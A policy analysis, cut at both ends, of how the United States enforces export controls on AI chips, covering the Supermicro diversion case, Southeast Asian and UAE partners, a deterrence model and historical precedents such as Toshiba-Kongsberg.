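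Prosecuting a foreign official would be much harder. International law protects sitting heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers from foreign criminal courts. It generally protects other officials for acts they performed on behalf of the state. Sheikh Tahnoon would therefore have a better claim to immunity for what he did as the UAE's national security adviser than for what he did as G42's chairman. Evidence that he acted as an official would help Washington show that the UAE was responsible, but it would also strengthen his claim to immunity. An American administration would also be very reluctant to charge the brother of the UAE's president.

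State-owned companies have less protection. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act did not shield Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from prosecution for allegedly helping Iran evade sanctions. An appeals court rejected the bank's remaining immunity claim in 2024.

#### Extradition

An American arrest warrant has no force abroad, so prosecutors must either wait for a suspect to travel or ask another government to hand the suspect over. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, though Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing native-born citizens. It has no such treaty with Indonesia, the UAE or Taiwan.

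Even with a treaty, extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. This is a serious obstacle for export controls that only the United States has adopted. In 2012 Singapore's High Court allowed the extradition of two men accused of illegally exporting military antennas from the United States to Singapore and Hong Kong. The United States also wanted two others over radio parts shipped to Iran, some of which had turned up in roadside bombs in Iraq. The court refused to extradite them because it found no matching offense under Singapore's law.

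Countries sometimes hand over suspects even without a treaty. Indonesia arrested one of those two men, Lim Yong Nam, in 2014 and handed him over in 2016. An American judge later sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

Prosecutors can sometimes get around the problem by charging fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, on American fraud charges over the company's business in Iran. A Canadian judge accepted that the alleged fraud would also be a crime in Canada. China detained two Canadians days after the arrest and held them until Meng reached a deal with prosecutors in September 2021. A partner government that arrests a prominent Chinese executive for Washington could face similar retaliation.

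### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors have made their most detailed allegations about AI chip smuggling against three people associated with Supermicro, the Californian server maker. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for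 shipment to China. Company-1's executives and the defendants allegedly produced false records to persuade Supermicro that Company-1 was the real user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no figure for diversion in any other period, although news reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as smuggled. If the $510 million was all eight-chip B200 servers at the American price implied by the Financial Times's reporting, the servers would have held about 12,500 chips, over a third of the number Commerce approved for G42. The real number could be quite different because the controlled chips in the indictment also include the older H100 and H200.

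The defendants allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking physical copies, to replace the real ones already sent to China. Supermicro's auditors inspected a warehouse of them in August 2025. Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers, and surveillance cameras recorded them. 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私*, a Taiwanese news report, dates that inspection to December 2025 and adds that Sun lied to the officials. Switching on a random sample of the machines would have been much more likely to reveal the fraud than comparing labels.

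Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He admitted conspiring to break export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes it hard to deny that someone diverted servers, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew.

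Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The judge moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The company's response could produce documents that matter to his defense, according to *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). Liaw's trial will come six months before Sun's sentencing, which leaves time for Sun to testify if his deal requires it.

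Chang has not appeared in court. The Justice Department called him a fugitive when it announced the charges. He and Sun are both Taiwanese citizens, but the FBI was able to arrest Sun because he was in California.

#### Could the companies be punished too?

Supermicro emphasized in its statement on the indictment (2026) that it was not a defendant. In August it said an independent investigation had found no knowledge of the scheme among its current senior leaders. American law can still make a company criminally responsible for what an executive does partly for its benefit, and the alleged scheme brought Supermicro billions of dollars in sales. But prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance team, which makes the company look partly like a victim.

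A civil case would be simpler because BIS wouldn't have to prove intent. If Supermicro were liable for the $510 million of servers, the maximum civil fine would be about $1 billion. A $1 million criminal fine would be about 0.2% of the servers' value, so prosecutors would need to seek forfeiture or a fine based on the gains to take much of the money.

The March indictment charged nobody at Company-1. According to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and said Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba denied any business ties with OBON or Supermicro and said its data centers had never used banned Nvidia chips. If the identification is right, a Thai investigation could embarrass the Thai government, although OBON's link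 to the initiative is not evidence that officials knew about the diversion.

### Smaller American cases

Prosecutors have also charged people who allegedly tried to buy chips from American sellers. In March 2026 they accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of seeking millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company, to send to China through Thailand (MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026)). The charge is conspiracy, which prosecutors can prove without showing that the chips reached China.

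Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips over about seven months. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider investigation, which gives some idea of how much prosecutors can recover when the sellers and their goods are in the United States. In early October 2026, prosecutors charged another man, in California, with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, according to Constantin.

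These cases are mostly against people on the American side of the trade. Southeast Asian governments can pursue the brokers, warehouse owners and buyers in their own countries more easily than the United States can.

### When the partner government prosecutes

In its main case, Singapore charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, and a Chinese national, Li Ming, with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers were worth about $390 million, and Singapore had traced them as far as Malaysia. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as for a criminal violation of US export controls. The court repeatedly adjourned the case in 2025 while police waited for information from abroad.

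Singapore charged fraud because its lists of controlled strategic goods are based mainly on international agreements, which do not include the US limits on AI chips. A trader can therefore legally export a chip from Singapore that would need a license under the EAR. But Singapore can prosecute a trader who lies to Dell or Supermicro about the buyer.

This gives Singapore a way to punish smugglers without enforcing another country's export controls, but it depends on evidence from the supplier that was lied to. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, and the company replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had fully cooperated with American and Taiwanese officials, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. A supplier has less reason to help if its employees are suspects in the United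 States, since anything it tells Singapore could end up in an American court.

Taiwan has a similar legal problem. Its investigators raided Supermicro's offices there in June 2026, although re-exporting the chips to China is not a crime under Taiwanese law (Zafar, 2026, *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices*). Taiwan has also indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, in a case that involves avoiding customs controls (Tom's Hardware, *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*). Governments can evidently bring charges without copying the American rules, but they need a lie or a customs offense to base the case on.

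#### Malaysia's permit and its trade agreement

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. The ministry relied on a section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. Under that section, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be put to a restricted use must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. The ministry said at the time that it was considering adding AI chips to the list.

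The permit requirement gives Malaysia a law to enforce, and it could make extradition easier because some chip smuggling would now be an offense in both countries. But a smuggler who declares servers as "computer parts" won't apply for a permit, so customs officers still have to find the shipment. The requirement also doesn't affect a Malaysian data center that rents its chips to Alibaba, because the chips don't leave the country. When allegations about a shipment surfaced in March 2026, the government said it would determine whether anyone had broken Malaysian law.

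Malaysia made a broader promise in October 2025, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. In return for tariff relief, Malaysia agreed to cooperate with US export controls on sensitive technology and keep its companies from undermining them. Unlike G42's license conditions, this was a promise by the state. Washington could cite it if Malaysia knowingly let traders ship controlled chips to China, but only after the agreement took effect, which required further steps in both countries.

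The promise was contentious in Malaysia, where former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad accused Anwar of giving up the country's independence. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs didn't authorize them. Malaysia had made its concessions largely to reduce those tariffs, so the ruling removed much of its reason to honor the concessions. The following month, its trade ministry stressed that Malaysia follows multilaterally agreed trade rules, which is hard to reconcile with enforcing controls that the US adopted alone.

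In November 2026, BIS put Malaysia under the five-country license requirement despite Malaysia's permit system and promise. BIS may have thought Malaysia enforced them poorly, but other governments could reasonably conclude that adopting a permit system doesn't guarantee easier access to chips.

### What holds partner governments back

A government can inspect only goods that enter its territory, so Singapore's customs officers never see the many chips that companies in Singapore order for delivery elsewhere. If each government investigates only the part of the trade on its own territory, a smuggler can spread the purchase, storage and delivery across several countries so that no government has enough evidence.

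Data center investment also gives governments a reason to be cautious about enforcement. Thailand had attracted around $22.6 billion in data center investment by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. CNA reported that demand from Chinese customers had helped drive Southeast Asia's data center boom. A government that forced operators to drop those customers could lose construction work and tax revenue, even if every chip stayed in place. However, tolerating smugglers could now make it harder for a country to get chips, because BIS considers a country's enforcement when it reviews license applications. Operators without Chinese customers therefore have a reason to want stricter enforcement against operators that put the whole country's supply at risk.

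China, the largest trading partner of all five countries in the November 2026 rule, can also retaliate. Okun and Viterale point out in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that Beijing has punished South Korean, Australian and Japanese companies over their governments' decisions. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out US restrictions on Huawei chips could violate its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If Beijing took the same position on the new rule, a Malaysian operator that disconnected Alibaba could face penalties in China, while one that kept serving Alibaba without a license could lose access to Nvidia.

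Malaysia has already had trouble balancing the two. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would build an AI system with Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, after they had attracted attention in Washington.

American policy makes it harder for partner governments to defend cooperation at home. Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The licenses covered chips below the top of the range, so they don't contradict a ban on smuggling better ones. But a Malaysian politician could fairly ask why local companies should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia sells to them directly.

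### How the five governments responded in November 2026

Within hours, Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were assessing the effect on local companies and discussing "trusted access" with US authorities, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. HeadTopics also reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help with US checks. He expected Singapore to lose some transshipment trade but thought the loss was manageable, and he was mainly concerned about chip supply for companies and data centers in Singapore.

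Wong's offer is useful for finding diverted chips inside Singapore, but it doesn't cover the sales that concern investigators most, in which a Singaporean company orders chips for delivery elsewhere. To investigate those sales, Washington would need Singapore to share the company's contracts and payment records.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators on November 18 to comply with the rule, but said it was unclear how it would affect individual companies' financing. The government gives up little by telling operators to obey US law, since the operators need American chips anyway. His instruction also leaves open whether Malaysian officials will look for violations themselves.

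Official reactions from Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil received much less attention. The Thaiger, an English-language news site in Thailand, reported the objections of two Chinese ministries but quoted no Thai official. Thailand has an opportunity to show how far it will cooperate, because the company that Bloomberg identified in the Supermicro case is headquartered in Bangkok.

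## What does enforcement cost, and when does the threat of it deter?

A company or government considering breaking its chip terms has to guess whether Washington would cut off its supply. The answer depends partly on what a cut-off would cost the United States. That cost now looks small in Southeast Asia, but it would be much larger in the UAE.

### What the United States would lose

Losing a single customer would, in most cases, barely reduce Nvidia's revenue. That revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). That averages $600 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's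 latest quarterly revenue. The 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 would be worth about 1.5% of one quarter's revenue at the price per chip in Megaspeed's order.

Losing a whole region would cost more. Companies have invested over $30 billion in data centers in Malaysia and neighboring countries, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Even if all of that had gone to Nvidia in one year, it would be about 7% of what Nvidia's data center business now earns annually. The real share is probably smaller, because companies also used the money for land and buildings and spent it over several years.

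Nvidia has already paused some orders from operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). One source called the halt a stopgap until the government explains how to get licenses. Nvidia can probably sell the chips to someone else in the meantime. The day after BIS announced the November 2026 rule, the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If demand weakened, Nvidia would struggle to find other buyers, and enforcement would start to cost it substantial revenue.

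Some American companies may even gain from the November 2026 rule. Southeast Asian operators that lose Chinese customers may have to cut prices to attract new ones, people in the industry told Mint. American AI companies are the obvious replacements because they have trouble building enough data centers at home. Much of the rule's cost therefore falls on local operators and their lenders. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

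#### Why the UAE would be more expensive

American companies own data centers that a dispute could harm. In Malaysia, the exclusion for companies with US headquarters largely protects them, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) cites analysts who expect the American companies' projects to soften the impact on local builders. In the UAE, American companies are more exposed because they depend on the partner company, G42. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029, including its $1.5 billion stake in G42. G42 is also building a large campus that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. If BIS removed G42 from the UAE list, these companies could still import chips, but they might lack a finished building to put them in. The Emirati government could also delay their permits or electricity.

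The Iran war has already made some of these sites worth less than their owners paid. Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain went offline in early March 2026 and had not come back by July, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

The UAE could also withhold some of the $1.4 trillion it has pledged to invest in the United States. It has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, argues that these ties give Washington a strong incentive to keep allowing chip exports. But the UAE would hurt itself if it sold its existing stakes quickly, so it is more likely to hold back new money. Since the pledge covers many years, it would be hard to show that low investment in one year was retaliation.

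Nobody can sensibly estimate the dollar value of military cooperation with the UAE. US forces use Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi, and the US Navy relies heavily on the port of Jebel Ali in Dubai. But the UAE needs American protection, especially after Iranian attacks on its territory, so it would be unlikely to expel US forces over a chip dispute. It could instead share less intelligence or take longer to approve American flights.

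Inspectors cost little compared with the chips they check. BIS had eight export control officers abroad in 2025, according to Mint. A US official expected 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the president's budget request. Even at a generous $1 million each, 65 officers would cost $65 million a year, less than 4% of the price of G42's approved chips. But inspectors depend on cooperation. Data centers let them in partly to avoid being blacklisted, so a company that BIS has already cut off has much less reason to admit them.

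### Could a partner switch to Chinese chips?

Nvidia warned that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The worry is that customers will turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and that Huawei will use the revenue to develop better chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* makes the same argument about the November 2026 rule. For partner countries, the argument is weak in the short term because Huawei has few chips to sell them.

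In June 2026 Huawei was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips in Latin America, its regional cloud chief told Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. By September it had no plan for a full expansion abroad because it couldn't make enough chips for China, according to Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei does supply limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, but Xu didn't name the countries or give a number.

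Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which would probably not meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The table compares the chips by TPP, which for Huawei's chips and Nvidia's R200 is calculated from the speeds that Tom's Hardware lists. The last column shows how many of each chip would match the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42.

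| Chip | Availability | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 119,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8.0 | 35,000 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 140,000 | 19.2 | 13,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 | 236,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 | 236,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 | 118,000 |

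Huawei's 2026 production target is 750,000 chips, which together would have about as much computing power as 111,000 B300s. If BIS cut off G42 before it received any of its approved chips, the company would need almost a third of Huawei's target to replace them. Huawei is very unlikely to send that many to Abu Dhabi while Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting for chips. These comparisons use peak speeds, so they leave out differences in software and in how well large numbers of chips work together. They also leave out electricity use, and Tom's Hardware expects Huawei's large systems to do much less computation per watt than Nvidia's.

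A partner with modest needs has better options. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, and a government could use a few thousand of them to run an open model for its own ministries. Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a $494 million government AI project in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. That would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. The number of chips was unclear. Huawei's revenue and production targets for 2026 imply a price of roughly $16,000 a chip, so the whole budget would buy about 31,000, but the project has other expenses too.

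Buying the 910C also carries a legal risk. The Trump administration warned in 2025 that using it could violate US export controls. This warning should deter a country that still hopes to receive Nvidia chips, but it would have less effect on a country that Washington had already cut off.

Huawei's chip supply should improve. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its chips, wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years. But Nvidia's chips are also getting better. A B300 has nearly seven times the rated computing power of an Ascend 950PR, and an R200 will have nearly nine times that of a 960DT. Huawei's chips could therefore become easier to get while falling further behind Nvidia's.

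The argument that enforcement could backfire is stronger inside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling another 22%. If enforcement takes away a large part of that, Chinese companies will buy more from Huawei. But Xu says that China must become entirely self-sufficient in chips anyway, so the November 2026 rule probably adds urgency to an existing policy. More Chinese demand would also leave Huawei with even fewer chips to export in the next year or two.

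The other option for a company cut off from chips is to rent computing power from an American cloud provider such as Microsoft. A Malaysian bank could do this quite easily, but it would be a poor substitute for a Malaysian company whose business is running a data center. A country can therefore have a much better alternative than the company that broke the rules.

### When does a breach pay?

A simple model shows how the alternative affects deterrence. Suppose a partner company expects to gain $G$ from a breach, such as the profit from selling chips to a smuggler. The other quantities are:

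- $p$, the chance that the United States detects the breach;
- $q$, the chance that detection leads to a cut-off;
- $r$, the chance that access will end whatever the partner does, for example because a new administration changes the policy;
- $V$, the value of continued access to American chips;
- $U$, the value of the best alternative.

If the partner complies, it keeps its access with probability $1-r$ and otherwise falls back on the alternative, so it can expect $(1-r)V + rU$. If it breaks the terms, it gains $G$ but has a probability $pq$ of being left with only $U$. Otherwise it is in the same position as a partner that complied. Subtracting one from the other shows that a breach pays if:

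$$G > p \times q \times (1-r) \times (V-U)$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss from a cut-off. To illustrate the formula, the table calculates this loss using invented numbers, starting with access worth $10 billion and an alternative worth $4 billion.

| Situation | $V$ (billion) | $U$ (billion) | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 | $4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | $1.2 billion |
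| Washington is less willing to act | $10 | $4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | $0.48 billion |
| Access may end anyway | $10 | $4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.6 billion |
| The alternative improves | $10 | $7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.6 billion |

If the partner could gain $800 million from a breach, it would comply in the starting case and break the terms in the other three.

Enforcing the terms can put Washington's bases and investments at risk, which lowers $q$. If a partner thinks Washington won't take that risk, it can expect to keep its chips even after inspectors catch it breaking the terms. Hiring more inspectors raises $p$, but this adds little deterrence if $q$ is close to zero, because the formula multiplies $p$ by $q$.

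The effect of $r$ is less obvious. A partner has less reason to behave well if it expects to lose its access anyway, and Malaysia's experience with its permit system may have given other governments that expectation. G42 has a similar problem because its place on the UAE list may lapse in April 2027. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had no idea how G42 could meet the condition that it become a US company. But a deadline also gives BIS an occasion to punish a recent breach, so it could raise $q$ as well as $r$.

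#### Companies with little to lose

The threat of a cut-off does little to deter a company set up for smuggling, because the company doesn't need to buy chips again next year and its owners can start another one. If it buys $100 million of servers and sells them in China at the 50% markup the Financial Times found, it makes up to $50 million before expenses. Only fines, forfeiture or prison are likely to deter its owners. The Institute for Progress estimate suggests that many smugglers have judged the risk worth taking.

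Tighter rules can also weaken the threat by reducing $V$. A data center that served only Chinese companies loses most of its legal business if it can't get a license under the November 2026 rule. Industry officials told Mint that some smaller operators may then find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. BIS could reduce this risk by deciding license applications quickly and giving operators time to find other customers before it refuses them a license.

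Larger companies have reacted as the US government would hope. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai-based data center operator that reportedly serves Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land deal and gave up its deposit. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly gone further than the rule requires and told buyers that they won't supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese companies. BIS hadn't punished any of these companies under the new rule, so the threat of enforcement alone seems to have changed what they did. Any of them could still break the rules secretly.

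#### What the model leaves out

In the model, the partner is a single decision maker that knows the odds and cares only about its average outcome. But a manager may profit from a violation while the whole company loses its chips. The difference between a company and its government matters even more. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the November 2026 rule would at worst cut Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is somewhat under $1 billion in an economy that grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. A government can absorb such a loss, but a cut-off could bankrupt a data center operator with large debts.

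In the model, the cut-off also comes immediately after the breach. In the Megaspeed case, the listing came about two years after the investigation began. Suppose the partner in the starting case would lose its $6 billion evenly over five years. A cut-off two years after the breach would leave only three-fifths of that loss, reducing the expected loss from $1.2 billion to $0.72 billion. A seller can shorten the delay by stopping sales itself, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed.

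Fines and damage to the partner's reputation would make a breach less attractive than the formula suggests. No threat will prevent an accidental breach, such as one where the operator fails to notice that a customer gave a false answer. To reduce accidental breaches, BIS would do better to require good customer checks than to increase the penalty.

### Are allies easier to pressure?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that a country gives up more under economic pressure from an ally than from an adversary, which is a reason to expect threats of enforcement to work well against friendly governments. A government that expects few future conflicts with the country pressuring it can focus on the immediate costs and will often concede to avoid them, while one that expects many worries that giving in now will make it look weak or strengthen its opponent.

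One example from the book's introduction is a dispute between the United States and Israel in 1991 and 1992, when the first Bush administration refused to guarantee $10 billion in loans unless Israel froze the building of new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir rejected the condition and lost the 1992 election, partly because of the dispute. Yitzhak Rabin's new government accepted the American terms. Drezner contrasts this with Iraq, which refused to withdraw from Kuwait even though UN sanctions cost it about half its prewar national output.

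The theory also predicts that governments will rarely threaten their allies. According to *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998), which tests the theory statistically, a government will do so only if its own costs are minimal and the ally stands to lose a lot. If the difference between the two sides' costs is small, the theory predicts that the government will not attempt to coerce an ally.

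This largely answers the objection that the United States depends on the UAE too, because Drezner's theory already allows for that dependence. Losing American chips would badly damage the UAE's plan to become a center for AI, but the United States could also lose investment and military cooperation in a dispute. The theory then predicts that Washington will avoid threatening the UAE, even though the UAE might concede a great deal if threatened. In the terms of the model above, $V-U$ is large and $q$ is small.

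For the same reason, his finding about allies is a poor guide to what would happen if Washington threatened the UAE. If governments threaten only the allies they expect to give in, many recorded threats will have succeeded, but those cases are much weaker evidence of how other allies would respond.

Some successful pressure doesn't appear in lists of sanctions. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a country that prefers conceding to suffering sanctions will usually concede before anyone imposes them. The UAE may be doing this now. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American owners, according to Just Security. This could be a response to the threat that G42 will lose its chips in April 2027, or something the UAE offered in return for a good deal. It would be a large concession, because G42 sells "sovereign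 AI" to governments that want to keep their data out of reach of American law.

Malaysia fits the theory differently. It has closer ties with China than a typical American ally, but the United States gives up little by enforcing the rules there. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in November 2026 that "we will comply" with the rules of the country concerned. The government also pledged to tell data centers not to host or serve companies that BIS had blacklisted, The Straits Times reported. This is a real concession from a government that stresses multilateral rules, but Malaysia gives up fairly little by making it, because BIS has blacklisted only a few companies with operations there.

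In *A model of economic coercion* (2010 online edition), the second chapter of his book, Drezner assumes that each government acts as a single rational decision maker. His Israeli example shows the limits of this assumption, because the concession came only after voters had replaced the government. The theory also describes a dispute between two sides, whereas a Malaysian government deciding how far to cooperate with Washington has to consider how Beijing will respond.

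### Cutting off everything or only part

A total cut-off inflicts the largest loss, but its cost can make the threat hard to believe. A smaller penalty may deter more if Washington is much more likely to use it. Let $a$ be the share of $V-U$ that a penalty takes away, and $q_a$ the chance that Washington imposes it after detecting a breach. The expected loss becomes:

$$p \times q_a \times (1-r) \times a(V-U)$$

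In the earlier case, Washington would impose a total cut-off only 20% of the time, so the partner's expected loss was $0.48 billion. Suppose Washington would instead be willing to withhold 40% of the partner's chips 80% of the time. If that takes away 40% of the value of access, $V-U$, the expected loss rises to about $0.77 billion. In this example, the smaller penalty deters more as long as it takes away over a quarter of that value.

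BIS can impose a partial penalty on a company by asking for more information, delaying the next license, approving fewer chips or blacklisting a single subsidiary. The Vanguard USA notes that BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with Entity List designations and import restrictions. Officials could match the penalty to the seriousness of the breach. If a late report and the sale of 10,000 chips to China both led to a total cut-off, a company that had already filed late would have less reason to avoid the sale.

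A partial penalty also leaves Washington with something more to threaten. After a total cut-off, the partner keeps running the chips it already has and has little reason to admit inspectors. If it loses only its next delivery, it can still secure later ones by cooperating.

The terms for G42 now make partial penalties harder to impose. Only a first batch of chips had reached the company before July 2026, according to Just Security, so BIS could have held back later batches under the licenses. The July 2026 UAE rule sets no quantity for G42. BIS can cut G42 off completely by deleting its entry, but to restrict only some of its purchases, it would first have to amend the rule, for example by adding an annual limit.

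Graduated penalties have weaknesses too. If a partner knows that its first breach will cost $50 million and expects to gain $200 million, it may commit the breach and pay the penalty. A slow series of warnings also gives it time to stockpile chips. The Tech Portal, citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies tried to secure computing power at overseas data centers in the days before BIS announced the November 2026 rule.

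The best order therefore depends on the breach. If a company files a report late, BIS can start with a small penalty and raise it if the company is late again. If thousands of chips are missing, BIS has good reason to stop all deliveries immediately and resume them in stages as the company accounts for the chips. A short suspension would harm the United States much less than a permanent cut-off, so a partner should find the threat easier to believe.

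## What happened when allies broke export terms before?

Washington had disputes with allies over export terms long before AI chips. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, broke a written rule by selling machines for making submarine propellers to the Soviet Union. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter program for buying Russian missiles, which Washington considered incompatible with the aircraft. The United States also withdrew cooperation from Israel over drones for China and from India over a nuclear test, but both countries said they had kept to their terms.

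### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and 15 allies, including Japan and Norway, used a committee in Paris called COCOM to agree on what they wouldn't sell to the Soviet bloc. Each member wrote the restrictions into its own law and enforced them itself.

In 1980 the Soviet Union was looking for machines that could cut very quiet propellers. COCOM members had banned such sales, but Toshiba Machine wanted the $17 million contract. It worked with Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, to pass the machines off as less advanced ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor. An American lawyer who later investigated the sales said Toshiba Machine's top management had authorized them. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* says Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and told Norway's trade ministry they were for simpler machinery at a civilian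 site.

In late 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the sale, revealed it in a letter to COCOM. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and did little more until the US government pressed them with further evidence. By the time the scandal became public in 1987, the machines had been running in Leningrad for over two years.

Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, tightened its export law and doubled its number of investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. A Tokyo court fined the company $15,000, less than 0.1% of the contract's value, and gave two executives suspended sentences. Japan and Norway recognized that their penalties had been too weak for such an offense, according to a US government paper in the CIA's files (1987).

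Because the machines weren't American, the United States had no license to revoke, so Congress targeted Toshiba's American sales. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 for an import ban that would have covered the whole Toshiba group. American businesses that depended on Toshiba products lobbied against it, and an industry representative told the Los Angeles Times that Congress was starting to see how much the ban could hurt these businesses (*Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, 1987). President Reagan also resisted mandatory sanctions, arguing that the diversion problem was broader than these companies' violations (Reagan Library, 1987).

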